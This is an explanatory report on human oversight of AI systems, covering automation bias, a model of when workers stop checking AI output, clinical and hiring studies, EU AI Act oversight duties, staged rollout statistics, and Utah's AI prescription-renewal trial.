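Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's output when their own judgement or other evidence should lead them to reject it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. An officer makes the first kind of error by sending the draft with the wrong deadline, and the second by overlooking a tenant's threat to sue because the software raised no alert. According to the *International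 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Rare errors are harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers missed an AI system's errors at those rates, cutting the system's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce missed errors from 35 per 1,000 cases to 3. That is a large improvement, but a manager who assumed that reviewers would still catch 93% of errors would expect them to miss fewer than one per 1,000 cases.

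Time pressure can worsen the errors people make when they follow wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which pathology experts used AI to help estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 38 of them, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement, and in 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistaken one. Experts abandoned correct judgements about equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

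Reviewers also have little to gain by disagreeing. An officer who rejects a draft has to spend 30 minutes writing a reply. An officer who approves a bad draft usually faces no consequences, because the tenant may not complain for weeks and the mistake may never be traced back. The temptation to approve is greatest when an output is hard to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more in those cases.

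### How a better system can produce worse results

A worker can stop checking the AI's work without being biased or careless. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is and chooses whatever gives the best personal return.

The worker makes two choices: d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and e, the effort spent checking the result, from 0 to 1. If the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. Let h be the chance that the worker gets a task right by hand, a the chance that the AI does, and f(e) the share of the AI's errors that the worker detects. Then:

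chance of success = (1 − d)h + da + d(1 − a)f(e)h

The three terms cover work done by hand, work the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker finds and corrects. The detection function f(e) is zero without effort, and each additional unit of effort raises it by less than the one before. Huang and colleagues' main example uses f(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2ke), where k is the worker's ability to check.

The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, so the worker has 14 points at stake. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, so it has 26 at stake. The worker bears the full burden of any effort, while the institution bears only 30% of it. The institution therefore wants the worker to take more care than the worker has reason to.

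Suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, spending 1.5 points of effort on each. This worker is a poor checker (k = 0.1), who would find only one in six of the AI's errors even when checking fully, which takes 1 point of effort. If the AI is right 65% of the time, full checking gains the worker only about half a point, less than the effort it takes. The worker therefore chooses between doing the task by hand and passing on the AI's answer unchecked.

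| | AI right 60% of the time | 65% | 70% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's return by hand | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Worker's return from unchecked AI | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Worker's choice | By hand | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI |
| Institution's result | 7.05 | 4.90 | 6.20 | 7.50 |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, the institution's result falls by almost a third. The worker gains a tenth of a point by switching, but the share of tasks done correctly drops from 75% to 65%.

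The change is abrupt because the worker's return is linear in d, which makes it best to delegate either everything or nothing. In this example, the worker switches to delegating everything when the AI is right 64.3% of the time. The institution doesn't regain its earlier result until the AI is right 73.3% of the time, so an AI with accuracy between those two figures leaves it worse off than having no AI.

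A good checker has the opposite effect. With k = 1, the worker would find two thirds of the AI's errors at full effort, so some checking is worth the effort. If the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker checks enough to find 60% of its errors, and the institution's result rises to 8.68. Two workers who were equally valuable before the AI arrived now differ greatly in value, and old performance reviews would not show which one is the better checker.

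These results are theoretical, and the point values are illustrative. The switch becomes gradual if delegation has a drawback of its own that grows as workers delegate more. But Huang and colleagues find that the basic problem remains under this and several other changes to the model. It gets worse if workers overestimate the AI, and tight time limits can also lead them to delegate more or check less.

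### Recruiters with better and worse advice

An older experiment tested a similar prediction with real workers. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job, solely on the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI, and another group had perfect AI advice. The rest had advice from a system that was right either 75% or 85% of the time, and they were told which figure applied. Only the last 32 applications counted towards the results.

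| Advice | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72.3% | |
| Weaker system | 30 seconds | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better system | 19 seconds | 74.4% | 85% |

The difference in time is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker system did better on a score that also counted how confident they were, but that result was of borderline statistical significance.

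Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that besides giving different percentages, the two groups' instructions described the better system as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", which may have affected how hard people worked. Collins also draws a different lesson from the accuracy figures. Recruiters who had the better system made decisions that were 74% accurate, while its advice was 85% accurate, so they would have been more accurate if they had followed it every time.

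Collins's reading fits the numbers better than the idea that firms should buy weaker systems. When the system makes a narrow prediction better than the reviewer does, the simplest remedy for poor review is to stop reviewing. This may not hold in real hiring, where a recruiter may also spot a forged certificate or a candidate whose career doesn't fit the form.

### Doctors with wrong advice

People can also trust a system too little. In a 2023 study of 180 radiologists reading chest X-rays, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that showing them an AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. High-confidence predictions improved accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated them as independent evidence, although the AI had used the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that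 most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

Huang and colleagues report results for one clinician from a related dataset of 38 cases. The clinician alone got 17 entirely right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15. Using the AI cut the time per case by a third, but by their calculation the clinician caught only about 9% of its errors.

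Wrong advice can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment was harsher than most real work because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

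Training people to question AI may not be enough. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model.

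Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached unaided.

Advice from a language model can still do more good than harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then answer again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

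The sources made wrong answers more persuasive. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, an officer who sees a policy document cited beneath a draft should read the relevant clause in the document itself.

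### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to be able to do the task unaided, and that ability may fade with disuse. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

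The 19 doctors were highly experienced, so a fall of six points in a few months would be alarming if lost skill caused it. The study was observational, so it can't establish that cause. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been more hurried in the second, when the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first period. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, but a change in patients or workload would also produce this result.

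A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others not to, then test both groups without it. An organisation can run a smaller test by having each reviewer regularly complete a few cases without AI. The results would show whether the reviewers' skills are declining, and working through the cases might slow any decline.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the housing association's model drafts 1,000 replies to complaints, and 10 contain a serious error that an officer could find by checking the tenant's file. A proper check takes nine minutes, but busy officers now spend about four. The association could try any of these remedies.

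| Remedy | Extra cost per 1,000 drafts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes the right outcome before opening the draft | 17 hours, at a minute each | Experiments show less over-reliance, but not its disappearance |
| Add 40 drafts with planted errors | 6 hours, plus writing them | Good in laboratory searches |
| A second officer rechecks 50 approved drafts | 7.5 hours | Weak for rare errors |
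| Limit drafts per hour so that each gets nine minutes | 83 hours | Indirect |
| Pay officers $10 for each confirmed error they find | $350 if they find 35 | Mostly theoretical |

If the officer makes a judgment before seeing the model's draft, the draft can't shape their first opinion. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. Judging first takes little time for a decision such as whether to offer a refund. Writing the whole reply first would take 30 minutes, so the model would save no time.

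Planting errors in the drafts makes errors less rare and lets the association measure how many its officers catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets after targets became rare again. If officers catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, the association can estimate that they catch about 70% of real ones, give or take 14 points, and that about three of the ten serious errors reach tenants. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the software must prevent the drafts containing them from being sent.

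The association would learn much less from random audits. If three bad replies remain among roughly 1,000 approved drafts, rechecking 50 has only about a 14% chance of finding any of them. Audits might still encourage care, but the penalty for a missed failure would have to be large. In Huang and colleagues' example, the poor checker returns to working by hand if the penalty for an uncaught failure rises by one point. With one case in 20 audited, the added penalty for each failure an auditor found would have to be 20 points, more than everything else at stake. Penalties that severe would probably lead officers to reject good drafts or hide mistakes.

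A limit on cases per hour is the most expensive remedy in the table, but it mostly restores checking time that the association should already have counted. The earlier average of 19 minutes per reply included nine minutes of checking. When officers check for only four minutes, a reply appears to take 14 minutes, but part of that saving comes from not checking. The limit gives officers time to check, but the association still needs to plant errors to find out whether they use it. Time per case is also central to the dispute over clinicians who review denials for Medicare, the US health programme for older people.

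Pay changes the incentive directly. In the model, if the institution gives the poor checker slightly more than one extra point for each success, the worker goes back to doing the task by hand and the institution's result rises from 4.90 to about 6.30. Paying the same worker to check would raise it only to about 5.2, because this worker finds few errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy, about half an hour's average pay, but those with the better system still spent less time on each application than those with the weaker one. A payment for errors found should cover only confirmed errors, or officers will profit from flagging everything.

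Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify. A link to the exact line of the tenant's record may therefore help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

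The association should start with planted errors. They cost little, and they can show whether any other remedy is worth its price.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

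These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that starts using a system to screen job applicants in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight rules for years.

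The same regulation weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies still make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who has the final say. That person may also take the blame for an error that few people would have caught.

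The housing association's test of sorting repair messages shows how human review could become an excuse for buying a bad system. System B marked eight of the ten real emergencies as routine. A reviewer who caught half of those errors would still leave four emergencies marked as routine, while System A missed only one with no reviewer.

The experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 emphasises, did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, who had trained for 20 hours. But Green's argument applies less fully to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy. A reviewer with a low catch rate can also still be useful, because someone with the authority to stop a system can halt a fault that affects hundreds of people,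 even after missing the first few cases.

Green proposes that before agencies rely on an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Most organisations could provide that evidence. A rule could require them to report what share of planted errors their reviewers catch and how long the reviewers spend on each case. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent and have the power to intervene, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

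## Introducing the system in stages and watching its results

A test on last year's messages can't show how a system will perform once tenants and staff start responding to it. The housing association can find out at limited risk by introducing its repair-sorting model in stages, letting it act alone only after people have watched it handle live messages.

| Stage | What happens to each message | What the association needs to see before moving on |
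|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model labels it, but staff sort it without seeing the label | The model's errors would have cost no more than the staff's |
| Prior approval | A dispatcher confirms the label before it takes effect | Dispatchers catch most planted errors and rarely need to change a label |
| Later review | The label takes effect at once, and a dispatcher checks it the same day | Errors stay within the agreed limit, and staff correct them before they do much damage |
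| Alone, with audits | Dispatchers check a random sample | Audits continue for as long as the model runs |

Silent running gives the fairest comparison because the model's decisions can't influence the staff's. But it saves nothing, so managers will be tempted to skip it.

Later review makes sense only if staff can still undo a mistake when they find it. A doctor who reads a 90-day prescription the next morning can usually stop it before it does harm. A dispatcher who doesn't read a message about gas until that evening may be too late, so those messages should always stay in the prior-approval stage.

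As with the first test, the association should set its pass marks before a manager who has promised the savings is tempted to lower them.

### How many clean cases are enough

The 3/n limit on errors that never appear in a trial also shows how long each stage should last. It comes from setting to 5% the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases when the true error rate is p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

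The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one error turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

| Cases reviewed | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error | Chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 95% |

Only cases where the error could have happened count towards n. The model can miss an emergency only when a message is about one, and 1,000 messages contain about ten. Even if the model catches all ten, it could still be missing up to a quarter of emergencies in the long run. To bring that limit below 10%, it has to catch about 30 in a row, which takes some 3,000 messages, or eight weeks at 20,000 messages a year. If those weeks were in summer, the messages would include hardly any heating failures.

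The limits also assume that reviewners notice every error. If they catch only 70%, 250 cases with no reported errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.7%. Restarting the count after each failure weakens the test further. A system with a 1.2% error rate has a 5% chance of completing 250 cases without an error, but if the team tries ten times, it has a 40% chance of at least one such run.

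Most trials are too short to reveal a harm that happens once in 10,000 cases, but reviewers can look for the more common mistakes that lead to it. Suppose a system that renews prescriptions fails to ask about bleeding once in 200 cases, and one in 50 of those lapses leads to an injury. Injuries would occur only once in 10,000 cases, but reviewers who checked 1,000 cases would almost certainly find the lapse.

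### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions, under a scheme that lets the state waive rules for companies testing new technology. A patient proves their identity, chooses from about 190 medicines, answers questions about side effects and other drugs, and pays $4. The system can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days. It can't change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and it passes doubtful requests to a doctor.

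Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before release and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Medical Economics (2026) also gives the 250 figure per group. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the contract that the parties signed in October 2025, applies both numbers to patients overall. After these initial reviews, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

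The contract lists at least nine groups of medicines, so if 250 is the total number of patients rather than the number per group, an even spread would give about 28 per group. Finding no errors in 28 cases is consistent with an error rate as high as about 10%. Even 250 per group may hide problems with a dangerous drug among results for safer ones, since one group contains both aspirin and the powerful blood thinner apixaban. The number of cases reviewed in the second stage is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that stage as a check on 10% of cases. If that means 100 reviews instead of 1,000, finding no errors would be consistent with an error rate as high as 3% instead of 0.3%.

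The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any measure. The state can end the trial at any time and for any reason, but the contract does not specify when it should.

### What the 97% agreement means

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. Doctronic got its figure of 97% by counting a renewal as correct if either physician approved it.

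If only the unfavourable cases get a second opinion, the score can rise but not fall. Of every 100 renewals, the first physicians approved 91 and held back 9, and second physicians approved about 6 of those 9. If the two groups are interchangeable, the second physicians would also have held back about 6 of the 91 had they reviewed them, so both would have approved only about 85%.

All these physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and the physician would both approve the blood thinner, and the record would show agreement. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A better check would give a random sample of cases to doctors who have the patients' full medical records and don't know what the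 AI recommended. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better access to health records among the changes to the trial.

In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier data, perhaps because the larger total includes requests that patients abandoned or the system couldn't accept. Both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 of the reviewed renewals, or roughly 2% if physicians reviewed about 600.

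Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Because physicians still approve every renewal before release, this result reflects the AI and the physicians together and doesn't show what would happen without their review. Even if the report is accurate, zero events in 600 cases is consistent with a rate of up to 0.5%.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months.

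The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the usual standard of care. That answers the case for immediate suspension fairly well, but the board was mainly worried about the later stage, when renewals happen without a physician.

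The two sides also disagree about the human baseline. The board describes renewal as a careful reassessment, while Doctronic claims in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Both probably happen, and reviewers could find out how often each does by judging a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, mixed with the AI's, without knowing who made each one. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, which is encouraging, but a reviewer studying a file for a trial may take more care than a busy doctor.

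Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's only published study, which outside experts had not reviewed, compared diagnoses in 500 online consultations and did not cover refills. The company could have collected refill data by running its system in the background on renewals that doctors were already handling. Starting with prior approval was still a cautious choice, and the evidence so far supports continuing that stage more than moving past it.

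### When the cases or the system change

A model that met the pass mark in spring may no longer meet it by winter. If the share of messages that the association's model marks as emergencies rises from 6% to 9%, the cause could be a cold week or a fault in the model. The association can track this share along with the length, language and subject of messages, and have dispatchers label a random sample when any of these measures shifts.

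Suppliers also change the system. Physicians judged Doctronic's AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it had declined to renew, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help many patients. But the AI used to pass these cases to a doctor, so its record on easier cases would not cover them, and the count of clean cases should start again for that group. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns more broadly that once a tool is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

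The association should ask its supplier for notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The test can take little staff time. If both versions label the same 1,000 messages and agree on 985, staff need to judge only the 15 on which they differ to find out which version makes more errors, because both make the same errors on the other 985. To estimate how many errors each version makes in total, staff would also need to check some of the 985.

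### Outcomes that come late or never

Recent results often look better than they are. Suppose 40% of customers who dispute a fraudulent payment do so within a month. If a bank has received 200 disputes about last month's payments, it should expect about 500 in total. Comparing the 200 with the full total for an earlier month would suggest that fraud had fallen sharply. The bank should compare the counts for each month at the same point, such as 30 days after the month ends.

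When software declines a payment, the bank usually can't find out whether the payment would have proved fraudulent. If the bank then retrains the software only on approved payments, the software can keep wrongly declining payments from some kind of customer indefinitely, because the training data leaves out the legitimate payments it declined.

The bank can learn more by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise decline. Suppose it would normally decline 10,000 a month but lets 100 of them through, and 15 turn out to be fraudulent, so about 8,500 of the 10,000 were genuine. At the earlier prices of $100 for a fraud and $10 for a wrongly declined payment, the experiment costs $1,500 in fraud and saves $850, a net cost of $650. It also tests whether the fraud rate among these payments is above the bank's 9% threshold. With 15 frauds in 100 payments, the true rate could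 be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Three months of similar results would narrow the range to about 11% to 19%, enough to show that declining these payments is right on average.

Such an experiment would be wrong where one error could seriously hurt someone. A clinic shouldn't randomly approve blood thinner renewals that its system has refused, but it can ask a doctor to review a random sample of the refusals.

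A randomly chosen comparison group can also separate the system's effect from other changes. Suppose the association sends a random 5% of messages to dispatchers who work without the model. If repeat complaints rise from 6% to 9% in both groups over the winter, the weather is a more likely cause than the model. If they rise only where the model sorts the messages, the model is probably responsible. But with about 250 messages in the smaller group, a gap of three percentage points is only just distinguishable from chance. That group would also contain only two or three emergencies, too few to compare how many are missed with and without the model.

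### When to withdraw the system

The association needs to agree on rules for withdrawing the system before anything goes wrong. One serious error of a kind it has deemed unacceptable, such as marking a gas leak as routine, should be enough to return those messages to staff the same day. For more common errors, it can set the number that triggers withdrawal.

Suppose the association lets a model answer complaints alone, accepts serious errors in 1% of replies, and audits 200 replies a month. It should then find about two serious errors in each audit. If it withdraws the model whenever an audit finds six or more, it will withdraw a model that meets the 1% standard about once in five years. If the true rate rises to 5%, each audit has a more than 90% chance of leading to withdrawal. At 3%, the chance is only a little over half, so the problem may last another month or two. A lower limit would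 catch it sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

An organization can withdraw a system from some tasks and keep using it for others. Perrone reports that Utah removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list after safety concerns, while renewals of the others continued. Somebody on duty also needs the authority to stop the system without first persuading the manager who bought it.

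### Keeping enough people to take over

On 3 September 2026, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding. Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026) reports that the outage lasted nearly three hours for Claude and just over two for ChatGPT. Backspace sells telecoms services to businesses and has an interest in making automated support look fragile, but an organisation that used one of these systems and kept another as its backup could still have lost both on the same day.

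On the association's helpline, nine calls arrive each hour and the system settles half. If the association has halved the clerk's hours on the line, the clerk can handle five calls an hour. During a three-hour outage, all nine reach the clerk, so the queue grows by four an hour, or 12 callers in total. When the system returns, the clerk can shorten the queue by only half a call an hour, so clearing those 12 takes 24 opening hours.

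If the clerk can return to the line full time, capacity rises to ten calls an hour and the queue stops growing. The association can therefore keep most of the saving in ordinary weeks, as long as the clerk's other work can wait and the clerk still knows how to handle the simple calls. Switching the system off for an hour every few months would test both conditions.

Withdrawing a faulty model may leave the association without the system for months, which is much harder to cover. If training a new dispatcher takes three months, the association needs enough trained people to run a basic service for at least that long. The original comparison between the system and its staff should include the cost of keeping them.

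## Screening patients and job applicants

Screening means checking many people quickly to find the few who need a closer look. Most women in a breast cancer screening programme don't have cancer, and most applicants to a popular employer won't get the job. Researchers have tested AI on tens of thousands of people in both settings, so the evidence is much better than for most delegated work.

Screening suits delegation partly because there is so much of it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and there are too few radiologists. Screening also has a later stage that corrects false positives. A healthy woman who is wrongly flagged has further tests,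 which may frighten her but usually show that she doesn't have cancer. Similarly, if a recruiter invites a weak applicant to an interview, the interview will probably reveal the weakness.

When screening wrongly rules someone out, no later stage corrects the error. A woman whose cancer the screeners miss goes home until her next appointment or until she notices a lump. The hospital eventually learns about many of these misses, because the cancers grow and doctors diagnose them. But an employer that wrongly rejects an applicant rarely sees that person again, so it can't count its misses.

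### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

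The software therefore determined whether a mammogram got a second reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to call back.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
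| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. When two radiologists read every mammogram, screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, so a second radiologist read about one mammogram in eight.

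Both groups had the same rate of false alarms, about 15 per 1,000 women. Even with AI, roughly seven in ten of the women called back did not have cancer.

The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, so AI narrowly met this criterion.

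Detection improved much more clearly, but the benefit to patients is less certain. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports on 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it. At the rates in the table, radiologists using AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment. AI brought some women's diagnoses forward by a year or two, but other women may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

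According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening would help test this. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

### Whether the software could clear mammograms alone

If no radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, the programme would save most of the remaining 1,120 readings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in past mammograms, the version of the software that the Swedish trial used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The other 12.9% scored 9 or lower, which gives a rough idea of the share of these cancers that the programme would miss.

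At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women which only the single radiologist could catch. Finding them takes about 880 readings, or nearly 1,400 per cancer. If a reading costs $10, the programme pays about $14,000 per cancer, which many health services would probably accept.

A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would double the number of readings needed to find each remaining cancer. This may strengthen the case for letting the software clear patients with low scores, although the newer version was no better at giving high scores to cancers that appeared between screenings.

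Other programmes use AI as an extra check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it does not reduce the number of readings.

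### AI-led job interviews

In the Swedish trial, the software helped to judge the images. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI system that collected information for people to judge. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI, then interviewed them by telephone using the same guide as the firm's recruiters. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

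The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025). Of about 70,000 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 to the AI and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let the rest choose.

| Per 1,000 applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 97 | 87 |
| Job starts | 66 | 56 |
| Still employed after a month | 54 | 46 |

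The AI group received 12% more offers, 18% more of its members started work, and 17% more were still employed after a month. Almost half of the firm's recruiters had predicted worse retention, and only 13% had predicted better. According to the 2026 version, the workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive.

The rise in offers is weak evidence by itself, because recruiters knew who had conducted each interview and may have judged the AI's interviews more leniently. But 60% of the AI-interviewed applicants who accepted an offer were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the others. If recruiters had lowered their standards for AI-interviewed applicants, those hires should have left sooner.

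The AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to an AI. Decisions also took longer. Among people hired after applying remotely, the median time between interview and offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. A recruiter who has just talked to an applicant can decide straight away, but after an AI interview somebody has to review the recording first. The AI conducted interviews a few hours sooner, but the whole process took 22 days, compared with 19 for human interviews.

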